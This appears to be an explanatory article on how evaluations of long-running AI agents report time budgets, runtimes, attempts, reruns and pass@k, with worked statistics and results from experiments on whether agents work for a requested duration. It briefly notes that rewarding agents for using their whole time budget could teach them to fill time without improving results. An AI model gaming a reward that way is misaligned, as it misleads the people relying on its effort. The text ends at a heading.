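# Reported runtime and attempt counts in evaluations of long-running AI agents

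## What a time budget, a run and an attempt are

In July 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra produced a proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, a fifty-year-old problem about networks, in just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* set a minimum of eight hours before the model was to return or give up. The eight hours were an instruction, and the one hour was elapsed time as OpenAI announced it. Anyone who evaluates AI systems on long tasks has to deal with both kinds of figure and with the number of tries behind a success. Published results often give only some of this information, so readers can't tell whether a higher score came from a better model, a longer run or more tries.

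### The agent and its harness

A language model turns one piece of text into another. To repair a program or search for a proof over several hours, it needs software that passes it the task, runs the commands it writes, returns the output and ends the session. This software is called a harness, and an agent is a model together with its harness. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together, so a score measures both. Anthropic also uses "evaluation harness" for separate software that launches the tasks, records them and adds up the scores. Either harness can enforce a time limit.

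A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests whether agents can work for a requested time, using 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. Each run starts in a new container (a sealed-off software environment on a rented machine) with the files and tools that the benchmark normally provides. A supervising process outside the container starts a timer when the agent receives the task. The model writes a message, the harness runs any command in it and adds the output to the conversation, and the model writes again. This loop may repeat hundreds of times. When the session ends, the supervisor stops the timer, and the benchmark's own grader then scores the result. The agent can check a clock from inside the container, but it can't see or change the recorded runtime.

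Graders often check the state of the environment and ignore what the agent says about it. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database holds a reservation.

Long runs take too much time and money to repeat often. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko requested more than 600 hours of work from each agent, with single requests of up to 60 hours, and ran each task once at each of three requested durations. Running the whole set five times would have meant requesting over 3,000 hours per agent, or about four months if the runs were done one after another. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had six models try to speed up the training of a language model and allowed up to $10,000 in compute and operating costs per run, as reported in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Ten runs of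 one model could therefore cost up to $100,000.

Shorter tasks allow more runs. For the measurement described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR launches six independent runs per task, roughly 1,000 in all. These should take about a day, but the process takes at least one to two weeks because METR restarts runs when the infrastructure breaks or tasks need fixing.

### A request in the prompt and a limit in the harness

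People use "time budget" to mean either a requested duration or an enforced limit. A requested duration is a working time stated in the prompt, which the agent may not follow. An enforced limit is a cap on time, tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) or money. The harness stops the run when it reaches the cap, even if the agent is still working.

The time budget in *AgentTime* is almost purely a request. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the benchmarks' own caps and added a sentence asking the agent to work for a full stated period. If the agent returned early, nobody resumed the session or urged it to continue. There was still a hidden cutoff at twice the longest duration requested for that task, and the researchers recorded the 41 runs that reached it separately from voluntary returns.

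The prompt printed in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) states a limit that really binds. It tells the agent that it has a time budget and a budget for model calls, names a command for looking up each of them, and adds that the harness will stop when either runs out. (It also mentions a default timeout of 120 seconds on single shell commands, which is yet another limit and says little about the length of the run.)

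"The agent had eight hours" can mean that someone asked the agent to work for eight hours, that the harness would have stopped the run at eight hours, or both. The time the agent actually used is a separate figure, the wall-clock runtime, which is measured outside the agent from the start of the run to the end. If nobody requests a duration and no limit cuts the run short, this is the natural runtime. Without a natural runtime for comparison, it is hard to tell whether requesting a duration had any effect.

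Enforced limits also directly affect scores. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lets evaluators cap clock time, working time, messages, model calls, tokens or cost. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* explains that a run that reaches a cap ends early and still receives a score, nearly always "incorrect". That score doesn't distinguish an agent that needed ten more minutes from one that would never have solved the task.

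### Hours, agent-hours, tokens and dollars

Wall-clock time is the easiest unit to understand, but it depends on how fast the provider serves the model. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) notes that a faster model gets more done under a wall-clock budget. On that paper's tasks, however, running tools took 54–73% of the wall-clock time for every model tested, which limited the effect of model speed. The budget mostly capped how much code an agent could run. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports anecdotally that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because response times vary with traffic. Anthropic did not quantify the effect.

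Inspect's "working time" is clock time minus the time a run spends waiting on failed and retried requests, queues for shared resources and human approvals. UK AISI warns that this measure can be too low, because Inspect doesn't count some background work done during a wait, and that a run can last much longer than its working-time limit. It advises evaluators to set a clock-time limit as well.

Clock time also doesn't show how many agents were working. Agent-hours, the wall-clock hours summed over all agents working in parallel, account for this. One agent working for 64 hours and 64 agents working for one hour each both use 64 agent-hours, but the single agent can build on what it found on the first day, while the 64 agents may spend much of their hour on the same dead ends. Some software limits a similar total under a name that suggests clock time. Docker, a maker of container software,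 documents a setting called `max_time` that adds up the durations of the agents' turns. Taken literally, this means a two-hour limit would run out after half an hour of clock time if four agents worked in parallel throughout.

Token counts don't depend on serving speed, but they do depend on the tokenizer, the rules a model family uses to split text. The same page of code can come to noticeably different counts in different families. Counts also depend on which tokens the evaluator includes, because the harness typically sends the conversation so far back to the model at each step. If an agent writes 1,000 tokens at each of 100 steps, it writes 100,000 tokens. Ignoring the task text and tool output, the input across all steps is 1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 99) = 4.95 million tokens, for a total of 5.05 million. A report could give either the output or the total as "tokens used", although the total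 is about fifty times larger. Inspect's token limit counts all tokens by default, but evaluators can switch it to output tokens only or to a weighted mix.

Dollars put all models on one scale, but the dollar cost of the same run changes when prices do. Inspect computes cost from a price list that the user supplies. In UK AISI's example list, Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs, per million tokens, $2.00 for input, $10.00 for output, $2.50 to store input in the provider's cache and $0.10 to read it from the cache. At these prices, the 100-step run above costs $10.90 without caching and about $1.73 if the provider caches everything it can. A dollar figure therefore needs a date and a price list, and preferably the token counts, so that readers can recalculate it.

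METR doesn't report the exact time an agent takes on a task because that time varies greatly with the inference provider (the company that serves the model) and the exact set-up. This is a fair reason to distrust comparisons of runtimes between laboratories, but a weaker reason to withhold the figures. If a runtime were published with its provider and set-up, readers could still judge roughly how much work the agent did to get a result.

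### Runs, attempts and reruns

A run is one continuous execution of an agent on one task, from when the agent receives the task until the session ends. An attempt is one try at a task that begins from a clean start and could have ended in a scored result. A rerun is a new attempt that a person or a program starts because an earlier one failed, timed out or broke down, or the evaluators discarded it. The stop reason is why a run ended: the agent declared itself done, reached a limit, crashed or refused, or a person stopped it.

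Sources use different terms. Anthropic calls an attempt a "trial". In Inspect, a "task" is roughly the whole test, and each problem in it is a "sample".

One run is usually one attempt, but the counts differ when a harness saves its state along the way. UK AISI describes a setting that stores a checkpoint every few turns, from which Inspect resumes when it retries a crashed sample. This produces two runs but only one attempt, because the second run did not start from scratch.

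Now take a task that somebody starts three times from scratch, with a two-hour limit.

| Start | Stop reason | Wall-clock runtime | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Crash: the container ran out of memory | 40 min | None |
| 2 | Time limit | 120 min | No solution |
| 3 | Agent declared itself done | 90 min | Correct |

An evaluator who counts every start reports 1 success in 3. One who sees the crash as an infrastructure fault and excludes it reports 1 in 2. One who counts only the last run, perhaps because the earlier ones seemed to fail from early setup problems, reports 1 in 1. None of these counts is false, but the runtime reported with them can range from 90 minutes for the successful run alone to 4 hours and 10 minutes for all three starts.

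Excluding crashed runs is sometimes fair, but it can bias the results. In Anthropic's experiments on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strictly enforced memory and processor allocations to 0.5% with no cap. Anthropic found that most of the tasks that crashed under the strict setting would have failed anyway. If that holds elsewhere, excluding crashed runs removes mostly failures and raises the success rate. Crashes also depend partly on what the agent does. On one task, some models began by installing a large stack of software and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution, while others took an approach that needed less memory.

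Inspect's rules would give yet another score for the table. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes an option that retries a run after an error, up to a set number of times. With that option on, Inspect would have replaced the crashed start automatically. The second start hit a time limit, which Inspect does not treat as an error, so it would have stood as the final result and the score would have been 0 of 1. The third start exists only because somebody had planned several attempts or decided afterwards to try again, and a reader needs to know which. UK AISI also warns that automatic retries can unintentionally distort results. If a bug affects only certain kinds of input, those inputs get "re-rolled" more often and may succeed more often. UK AISI advises checking afterwards whether the retried cases came out differently from the rest.

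Evaluations also need a rule for counting refusals. By default, Inspect scores a refusal on whatever the agent produced. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko instead excluded seven refusals, all within 30 seconds, from their main table. The table covers 659 runs for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 666 for each of the other two agents. They state the exclusion beside the numbers, so a reader can add the seven back.

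These choices all end up in one headline figure, usually pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks. With T tasks, and cᵢ successes in nᵢ attempts on task i, the estimate is

pass@1 = (1/T) × (c₁/n₁ + c₂/n₂ + … + c_T/n_T).

The task in the table adds 1/3, 1/2 or 1 to the sum in brackets, depending on who is counting. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is a different quantity and is never lower than pass@1 on the same tasks. The average can also hide large differences between tasks. METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. For the tasks with mixed results, it matters whether the agent was run once or several times.

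### METR's time horizon counts human hours

METR's widely quoted "50% time horizon" is a measure of task length, though it can be mistaken for an agent's runtime. It is the time a human expert takes to do tasks that METR predicts the agent will complete with 50% probability. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful completion times. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

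How long an agent takes doesn't affect its time horizon, except that each run has a token and time limit. GPT-5's horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes describes the difficulty of the tasks it could complete in about half of its attempts. It doesn't mean that GPT-5 worked that long on any task, and METR says that agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete. Conversely, an agent that runs for 16 hours may have a horizon of only a few minutes.

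## How reruns and selection change a success rate

An agent that succeeds in one attempt out of five will succeed about half the time if it gets three attempts and only the best one counts. This calculation rests on assumptions that often don't hold for benchmark results.

### Several tries at one task

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Then k independent attempts all fail with chance (1 − p)^k, and the chance P that at least one succeeds is

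P = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.2, the probability P of at least one success is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, or 49%, with three attempts and 67% with five. P is the same whether the attempts run in parallel or one after another. An evaluator who stops at the first success gets the same P for less money, because a limit of three attempts then leads to 2.44 attempts on average.

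Solving the equation for k gives the effective number of attempts, which is the number of independent single attempts that would produce the same P:

effective number = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p).

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and at least one of several attempts succeeds with probability P, then ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p) is the number of independent attempts that would produce P. For p = 0.2 and P = 0.488, this gives 3. If three attempts produce only P = 0.36, it gives ln 0.64 / ln 0.8 = 2, so the three attempts were only as good as two independent ones. This can happen when attempts share something, such as a saved plan. Suppose that in four cases out of nine all three attempts follow the same plan and so succeed or fail together, while in the other five they are independent. Then P = 4/9 × 0.2 + 5/9 × 0.488 = 0.36.

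Another formula goes by the same name. *UpSkill* (2026) discounts k attempts to k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts, and describes this as a crude heuristic. In the saved-plan example, ρ is 4/9 and the formula gives 1.6 instead of 2. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the same expression and shows that it is exact for a different purpose, calculating how precisely k attempts measure the success rate. The logarithmic version is the right one here because the chance of at least one success depends on more than the correlation between pairs of attempts.

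Fresh attempts at the same problem can be nearly independent. Bay and Yearick analysed a log in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, answered 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times each in each of five sessions. After accounting for the difficulty of each problem, they found a remaining correlation of about 0.0007. However, these attempts were single answers. Long agent runs have more shared causes of failure, such as a faulty container image, a slow provider or a file left over from an earlier run.

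Earlier attempts can also improve an agent's chances on later ones. *VRL-Bench* (2026) gives an agent up to T complete trials at a task and stops at the first success. The environment resets each time, but the agent may keep notes it wrote during failed trials. If the first trial has a 20% chance of success and the notes raise the second to 40%, the chance of success within two trials is P = 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 52%. Reaching 52% with independent attempts at 20% each would take about 3.3 attempts. The benchmark calls its measure SR@T, the success rate within T trials, which avoids confusion with pass@k, where attempts must be independent.

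### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of runs

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced the standard estimator of pass@k and Codex, then a code-writing model from OpenAI. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to try each task k times and record whether any try succeeds, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead generated n = 200 samples per problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed

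pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no success. Averaging over the tasks then gives the benchmark's pass@k.

Suppose 3 of 10 runs succeed and k = 3. There are C(10, 3) = 120 possible groups of three runs, and C(7, 3) = 35 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 35/120 = 71%. Putting the observed success rate of 0.3 into the earlier formula gives 1 − 0.7³ = 66%. This is lower because it amounts to choosing three runs with replacement, so the same failed run can count two or three times.

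The plug-in figure is too low on average. Suppose p = 0.5 and k = 2, so the true pass@2 is 75%, and the evaluator makes only two runs. The probability is 25% that both fail, 50% that exactly one succeeds, and 25% that both succeed. The plug-in formula gives 0%, 75% and 100% in these cases, for a weighted average of 62.5%. The estimator of Chen and colleagues gives 0%, 100% and 100%, for a weighted average of 75%. Chen and colleagues found that the plug-in figure is still too low even when n is more than five times k, and that plug-in results can look better just because the evaluator drew more samples.

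*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains that the pass@k estimator needs independent attempts and a number of attempts, n, that is reasonably large relative to k. The paper criticises using the number of test cases in one submission as n. A program that passes nine out of ten tests counts as one failed attempt, not nine successful ones.

If none of the n runs succeeds, the estimate is zero for every k up to n, and so is its estimated standard error. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that this doesn't establish that p is zero. An agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time.

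Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that n runs per task generally determine a benchmark's pass@k only up to k = n, however many tasks there are. For larger k, the counts alone usually give only a range. They illustrated this with data published by other researchers, who had collected 10,000 answers from Llama-3-70B-Instruct to each of 128 mathematics problems. With only 16 answers per problem, the average chance of failing 1,000 times in a row could have been anything from 0.003% to 7.6%. The estimate from the full data was 3.1%. A forecast of pass@1000 from 16 runs therefore depends heavily on which curve the forecaster chose to fit.

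### Tasks of unequal difficulty

So far p has been the chance of success on a single task, but a published pass@1 is an average over many tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds with chance 0.4 on half the tasks and never on the other half. Its pass@1 is 20%. With three attempts it solves 1 − 0.6³ = 78% of the easier half and none of the rest, so its pass@3 is 39%, compared with the 49% that the formula gives for p = 0.2. Putting 39% and 20% into the inversion gives 2.2 effective attempts, even though all three attempts were independent.

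In the extreme case, the agent always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never solves the others, so its pass@3 is 20%, the same as its pass@1. An average success rate of 20% is therefore compatible with any pass@3 between 20% and 49%. Bay and Yearick prove that the textbook formula gives an upper bound on pass@k when success rates differ between tasks. Milletarì and Kundu explain that the remedy is to compute pass@k for each task and then average the results.

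METR's GPT-5 results are close to this extreme, with tasks split about evenly between always solved, never solved and mixed. If each mixed task had a 50% success rate, the average would be 50% and pass@3 would be 62.5%, compared with the 87.5% predicted by the simple formula.

More attempts can also hide a real difference between two models. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after extra training by reinforcement learning, on a benchmark of about 500 business tasks. With single attempts, the trained version was ahead in all five business areas, by 3.9 to 14.5 percentage points. When a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded (pass@5), the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 the two versions were almost indistinguishable. This is probably because training made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes.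 Pass@20 scores don't show that improvement, though someone who has to rely on a single attempt would notice it.

### Timeouts, discarded runs and best runs

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent once on each of 100 equally difficult tasks and gets 20 successes, 50 ordinary failures and 30 timeouts. The score depends on what the evaluator does with the timeouts.

| Treatment of the 30 timeouts | Calculation | Score |
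| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Rerun each one once | (20 + 30 × 0.2) / 100 | 26% expected |
| Discard them | 20 / 70 | 29% |
| Rerun each one until it finishes | 0.2 / (1 − 0.3) | 29% expected |

The evaluator should expect 6 of the 30 reruns to succeed and 9 to time out again. Rerunning those 9 raises the expected score to 27.8%, and with further rounds it approaches 28.6%. Discarding the timeouts gives 28.6% without any reruns, because both methods measure how often the agent succeeds when it finishes in time.

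Rerunning timed-out attempts and discarding them give the same success rate only if timeouts occur at random. If the 30 timeouts all came from hard tasks that the agent never finishes in time, rerunning them would leave the score at 20%. Discarding them would still give 29%, because it would remove the hard tasks from the test.

The fairer figure depends on the cause. If the provider's servers were down for an afternoon, 29% is the better estimate of how the agent would do on a working service. If the agent was too slow, 20% is its success rate under that limit. Singh and Singh treat p as a property of the whole procedure, including the resource limit and the scorer, so a different limit means a different p. They note that counts collected by running some tasks more often because of earlier outcomes don't fit the model behind a fixed-n analysis. An evaluator who has made 100 runs plus 30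 selective reruns can't just enter 130 runs into the pass@k formula.

Discarding timeouts can also distort comparisons between agents. A second agent with 20 successes, 80 ordinary failures and no timeouts scores 20% under every rule in the table. If the evaluator discards timeouts, the first agent appears nine points better, although both agents solved 20 of 100 tasks.

The effective number of attempts makes different selective reruns comparable. Rerunning the 30 timeouts once brings it to about 1.35 attempts per task. Rerunning all 80 unsuccessful runs once would give an expected success rate of 36%, which corresponds to exactly two attempts per task.

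"Best of three" can also mean that someone ran the whole benchmark three times and published the highest total. This raises the score much less than keeping the best of three attempts on every task. With 100 tasks at p = 0.2 each, the total varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best of three totals averages about 23%. Keeping the best of three attempts on every task gives 49%. Chen and colleagues selected among whole-benchmark results when they compared Codex with GPT-Neo, an openly available model. They tested GPT-Neo at three settings of the sampling temperature, which controls how random its output is, and disclosed that they reported the best result, so readers can allow for it.

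### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator can use eight agent-hours on one long run or on several shorter ones. Suppose a run has a 10% chance of succeeding within one hour and a 40% chance within eight. Eight independent one-hour runs, each from a clean start, have a 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57% chance of producing at least one success. They would also finish in an hour if run in parallel.

Restarting works better here because a long run is less likely to succeed in a later hour than in its first. Out of 100 long runs, 10 succeed in the first hour and 30 more over the next seven. A run still going after the first hour therefore has about a 5.6% chance of success per hour, while a fresh run has a 10% chance in its first hour. An agent that has taken a wrong approach may spend hours on it.

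If a one-hour run had less than a 6.2% chance of success, eight restarts would be less likely to produce a success than one long run, which has a 40% chance. If the task needed at least three hours of computation, one-hour runs would never succeed.

*SEAR* (2026) tested whether to use a fixed budget for one long run or several shorter ones. Agents developed control policies for robots in either one full-length session or three sessions a third as long, and the researchers kept the best of the three. Whether splitting the budget helped depended on how long the model took to reach its first success. With three times the budget, repeating full-length sessions helped every model. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) compares the expected gain from continuing a run for one more iteration with the gain from starting afresh. This is the comparison to make at each point where a run could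 stop. The paper also tests a Luby schedule, a fixed pattern of many short runs and a few longer ones, for cases where nobody knows the best run length in advance.

The cutoff must be set before the results come in. A researcher who looks at when the successes arrived and picks the cutoff that would have caught most of them will overstate the benefit of restarting. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) guards against this in experiments on 19 software issues, including a comparison of one run of 60 model calls with repeated runs of 30 calls. The researchers fixed the stopping rule for each experiment before seeing any new outcomes. They also restored the code to its original state before every attempt.

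All these gains depend on a way to recognise the successful attempt. If nobody can tell which of eight one-hour runs worked, picking one at random succeeds 10% of the time, and the other seven runs are wasted. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests choose the best sample. Codex-S, a further trained version of Codex, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample and 77.5% with 100 samples when the tests were used to choose among them. Choosing the sample to which the model assigned the highest average probability solved only 44.5%. In the Llama-3.2-1B log that Bay and Yearick analysed, 256 attempts included a correct answer for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only 45%.

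An imperfect checker falls in between. Suppose each one-hour run has a 10% chance of being right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. An evaluator who makes up to eight runs and stops at the first accepted answer has a 49% chance of ending with a right answer and a 22% chance of ending with a wrong one. More runs can't raise the chance of a right answer above 69%, because only 69% of accepted answers are right. *SEAR* reports a similar problem, in which the attempt with the highest validation score was often the one that had overfitted to the validation cases.

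A long run with access to a checker is a series of tries. An agent repairing a program can change the code, run the tests, see them fail, undo the change and try something else. If it does this ten times with a 5% chance of success each time, its overall chance of success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. The benchmark counts this as one attempt, so pass@1 is 40%. If the same agent stopped after its first change and the evaluator ran it ten times, pass@1 would be 5% and pass@10 would be 40%. The agent does much the same work in both cases, but it is counted as one attempt in the first and ten in the second.

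Real runs differ from ten coin flips because an agent can learn from a failed test. But the example shows why pass@1 means little unless the reader also knows the runtime and which checks the agent could use. The harness may also do the checking. *SEAR*'s harness grades a snapshot of the agent's work every five minutes, and its learning curves plot the best validation score so far, so a one-hour session has about a dozen chances to set a new best.

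### When the number of tries is missing

When a report gives a score but no k, readers can still work out a minimum for k if someone else has measured the agent's average single-attempt rate on the same tasks under the same limits. Unequal task difficulty can only lower the score that a given number of independent attempts produces, so the real number of attempts is at least the effective number. For example, an agent that averages 20% needs at least 2.2 independent attempts per task to score 39%, so at least some tasks got three or more. This reasoning fails if the agent carried notes from one attempt to the next.

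If p is also unknown, one success shows only that p is above zero. An agent with p = 50% has an even chance of success on its first attempt, while an agent with p = 1% needs 69 attempts for the same chance, and a developer could announce either result in the same way. A known budget narrows the range of p slightly. If a developer spent at most 1,000 agent-hours and every run lasted eight hours, there were at most 125 attempts. If p were below 0.04%, the chance of any success in 125 attempts would be under 5%, so such low values are implausible. Even this weak bound requires the developer to publish both the runtime and the total agent-hours.

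The number of problems matters as much as the number of attempts per problem. If an agent makes k attempts at each of M problems, and each attempt succeeds with chance p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^(Mk). With p = 0.1%, the chance is 50% for 700 attempts at one problem, one attempt at each of 700 problems, or seven attempts at each of 100 problems. In the last case, a developer who reports only that the agent solved a problem within seven attempts has disclosed 1% of the attempts. The same concern applies to announcements of solved open problems that don't state how many others the agent failed to solve.

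When problems differ in difficulty, trying many of them works even better than this formula suggests. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance per attempt of solving one problem out of 100 and cannot solve the others. One attempt at each problem gives a 50% chance of a success. A hundred attempts at a single randomly chosen problem give only about a 1% chance, because that problem is 99% likely to be one the agent cannot solve. A developer who wants an impressive result therefore has good reason to try many problems, and may well try more problems than it makes attempts at any one of them.

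A correct proof is correct however many failures came before it, but the estimated chance of solving the next problem should be much lower after one success in 700 problems than after one in two.

Repeated runs can't make up for a small number of problems. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs on each of 20 tasks whose success rates varied evenly between 0 and 1. The average success rate had a standard error of 7.3 percentage points as an estimate of performance on similar tasks. Treating the 400 runs as separate tasks would have given 2.5 points, which is about the standard error for one run on each of 400 different tasks. Bay and Yearick found a more extreme case in real data. On two mathematics benchmarks, 10,000 answers per problem gave only about as much information about average performance as two independent answers per problem.

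These calculations treat the tasks as a random sample of the kind of work being evaluated. Milletarì and Kundu point out that deliberately chosen tasks may need a different statistical model, and that more attempts can't correct for an unrepresentative mix of tasks. If a developer tries 700 problems and publishes repeated runs on only the ten that the agent solved, those runs show how reliably it solves those ten but not its success rate across all 700.

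## Experiments that ask an agent to work for a stated time

In the *AgentTime* experiments, how closely agents kept to a requested duration depended mostly on the model. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested duration in 63% of its runs, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did so in 4%.

### The instruction and the two measures

The 222 tasks range from multiple-choice science questions to rebuilding a program from scratch and training a small language model. Each task came with three requested durations, each typically four times the previous one, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. The shortest might be too little time for the task, and the longest was meant to be more than enough. The requested durations ranged from one minute to 60 hours.

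Each prompt ended with "Please work on this task for a full {N} {unit}", followed by a sentence telling the agent to do its best over that period. The agents had no other guidance on when to stop. Claude Code and Codex could check the time by running a command, and for the questions, the researchers supplied a clock as the only tool. The experiment therefore tests whether agents with a clock work for the requested time, not whether a model can sense time passing.

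Let R be the requested duration and T the measured runtime. A run that is too long misses by the factor T/R, and a run that is too short misses by R/T. The deviation is the geometric mean of these factors over all n runs:

deviation = exp[(|ln(T₁/R₁)| + … + |ln(Tₙ/Rₙ)|) / n].

An agent that works for exactly the requested time has a deviation of 1. Runs of half and twice the requested time both count as a factor of 2, so they don't cancel out.

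The within-task slope measures how much the runtime changes when the request changes. It is the b in

ln T = a + b ln R,

where each task has its own a, and b is the same for all tasks. With b = 1, a request for four times as long produces a run four times as long. With b = 0, the request has no effect. In general, a 16-fold longer request multiplies the runtime by 16^b.

The appendix lists individual runs, including these two tasks (all times in minutes):

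| Task | Requested | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A science question | 1.25 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| | 5 | 0.59 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| | 20 | 0.67 | 20.3 | 20.2 |
| A computer-aided design task | 5 | 13.4 | 10.0 | 5.2 |
| | 20 | 15.6 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| | 80 | 20.4 | 80.8 | 80.8 |

On the design task, Fable's runtime differed from the requested time by factors of 2.7, 1.3 and 3.9, which gives a deviation of 2.4. Its runtime increased by only half when the requested time increased 16-fold, a slope of 0.15. On the science question, it stopped sooner with the two longer requests than with the shortest one.

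An agent can have a slope close to 1 and still stop well short of every requested time. On one optimisation problem, Fable stopped after 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when the prompt requested 10, 40 and 150. It always used less than half the requested time, but its runtime grew roughly in proportion to the request.

### How closely the agents kept to the request

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
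| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harness | Claude Code | Codex | Codex |
| Within 5% of the request | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Early | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Late | 41% | 48% | 34% |
| Deviation | 2.86 | 1.77 | 1.18 |
| Within-task slope | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Effect of a 16-fold longer request | 1.9 times longer | 5.0 times longer | 12.1 times longer |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. When given a task's shortest requested time, it ran over in 79% of cases, at a median of 1.8 times the requested time. When given the longest, it stopped early in 89% of cases, at a median of 0.3 times the requested time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also report a slope of 0.59 for Fable, calculated across all tasks together. This overstates how much Fable responded to the requested time, because the longer requests went to harder tasks, which take longer anyway.

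The exception is open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. Fable's within-task slope was 0.77 on the five benchmarks of this kind and 0.16 on the other thirteen. At those slopes, asking it to work 16 times as long would make its runs about 8.5 times longer on open-ended tasks and 1.6 times longer on the rest. The five benchmarks cover optimisation contests, replicating research papers, rebuilding programs, training models and METR's public tasks. People are most likely to want multi-hour runs for this kind of work, but these benchmarks contain only 31 of the 222 tasks.

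Sol ran late on 91% of the shortest requests, but finished on time on 47% of the medium ones and 64% of the longest. Most of Astra's 247 misses were small. Astra ran late in 226 of them, and 167 of those were on a task's shortest request, where it typically ran 15% over the requested time.

The 5% band is strict for short requests. It allows an error of less than four seconds on a 75-second request, and a single agent step can easily take longer. On an eight-hour request it allows 24 minutes. The on-time percentages therefore depend on how many short requests the benchmark contains. For long runs, a more useful measure is how often an agent worked for at least 95% of the requested time. Fable did so in 45% of its runs, Sol in 87% and Astra in 97%.

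### Differences between models and between harnesses

Sol and Astra ran in the same harness, so the gap between them comes from the models. Fable ran in a different one, so Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also tested Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 18 questions and 16 longer tasks. After excluding refusals and errors, they compared 98 runs of each model in its usual harness with 98 in the other.

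| Within-task slope | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 0.92 |

Changing the model moved the slope by about 0.7, compared with about 0.15 for changing the harness. Astra followed the requested times far more closely in the less favourable harness than Fable did in the better one.

The harness had a larger effect on run length. Fable typically ran 1.7 times as long in Codex as in Claude Code on the same task and request. On the questions, it wrote 1.6 times as many tokens in Codex at about the same speed, so the extra time went to writing more rather than waiting for a slower service. The extra output didn't improve accuracy, as Fable answered 43 of the 54 question runs correctly in Codex and 48 in Claude Code.

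The provider is a possible confound, because the swapped runs went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers. When the researchers repeated 35 of Fable's question runs through OpenRouter without changing the harness, the deviation fell from 3.78 to 2.95, about as much as the harness swap had changed it. The slope changed by only 0.06, so it is the safer measure for this comparison.

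Some of Fable's long overruns happened because it started counting late. In one run that asked for 75 seconds of work, Fable reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the clock. It then paced itself from that reading and answered after 15 minutes. A harness that printed the elapsed time from the start might prevent this, but the experiments didn't include one.

*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, a blog post about an earlier stage of the project, had treated the harness as more important. It described Codex as often stopping at a certain time and Claude Code as continuing until it considered the task solved. However, each harness ran a different company's model in the post's main comparisons. The later swap supports a narrower claim, that the harness changes how long a run lasts but has much less influence on whether the agent follows a request.

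The models' training may explain the rest. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that including duration instructions in reinforcement learning could teach this skill, though they could not test this on commercial models. *Timely Machine* (2026) offers some support. It introduces Timely-RL, a training method built around wall-clock time, and concludes that training can greatly improve how models plan under a time budget. However, those budgets were only seconds long, and the method rewards a model for using its whole budget, which could also teach an agent to fill time unless the reward also depends on the quality of the result.

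### Runs that end on time without further work

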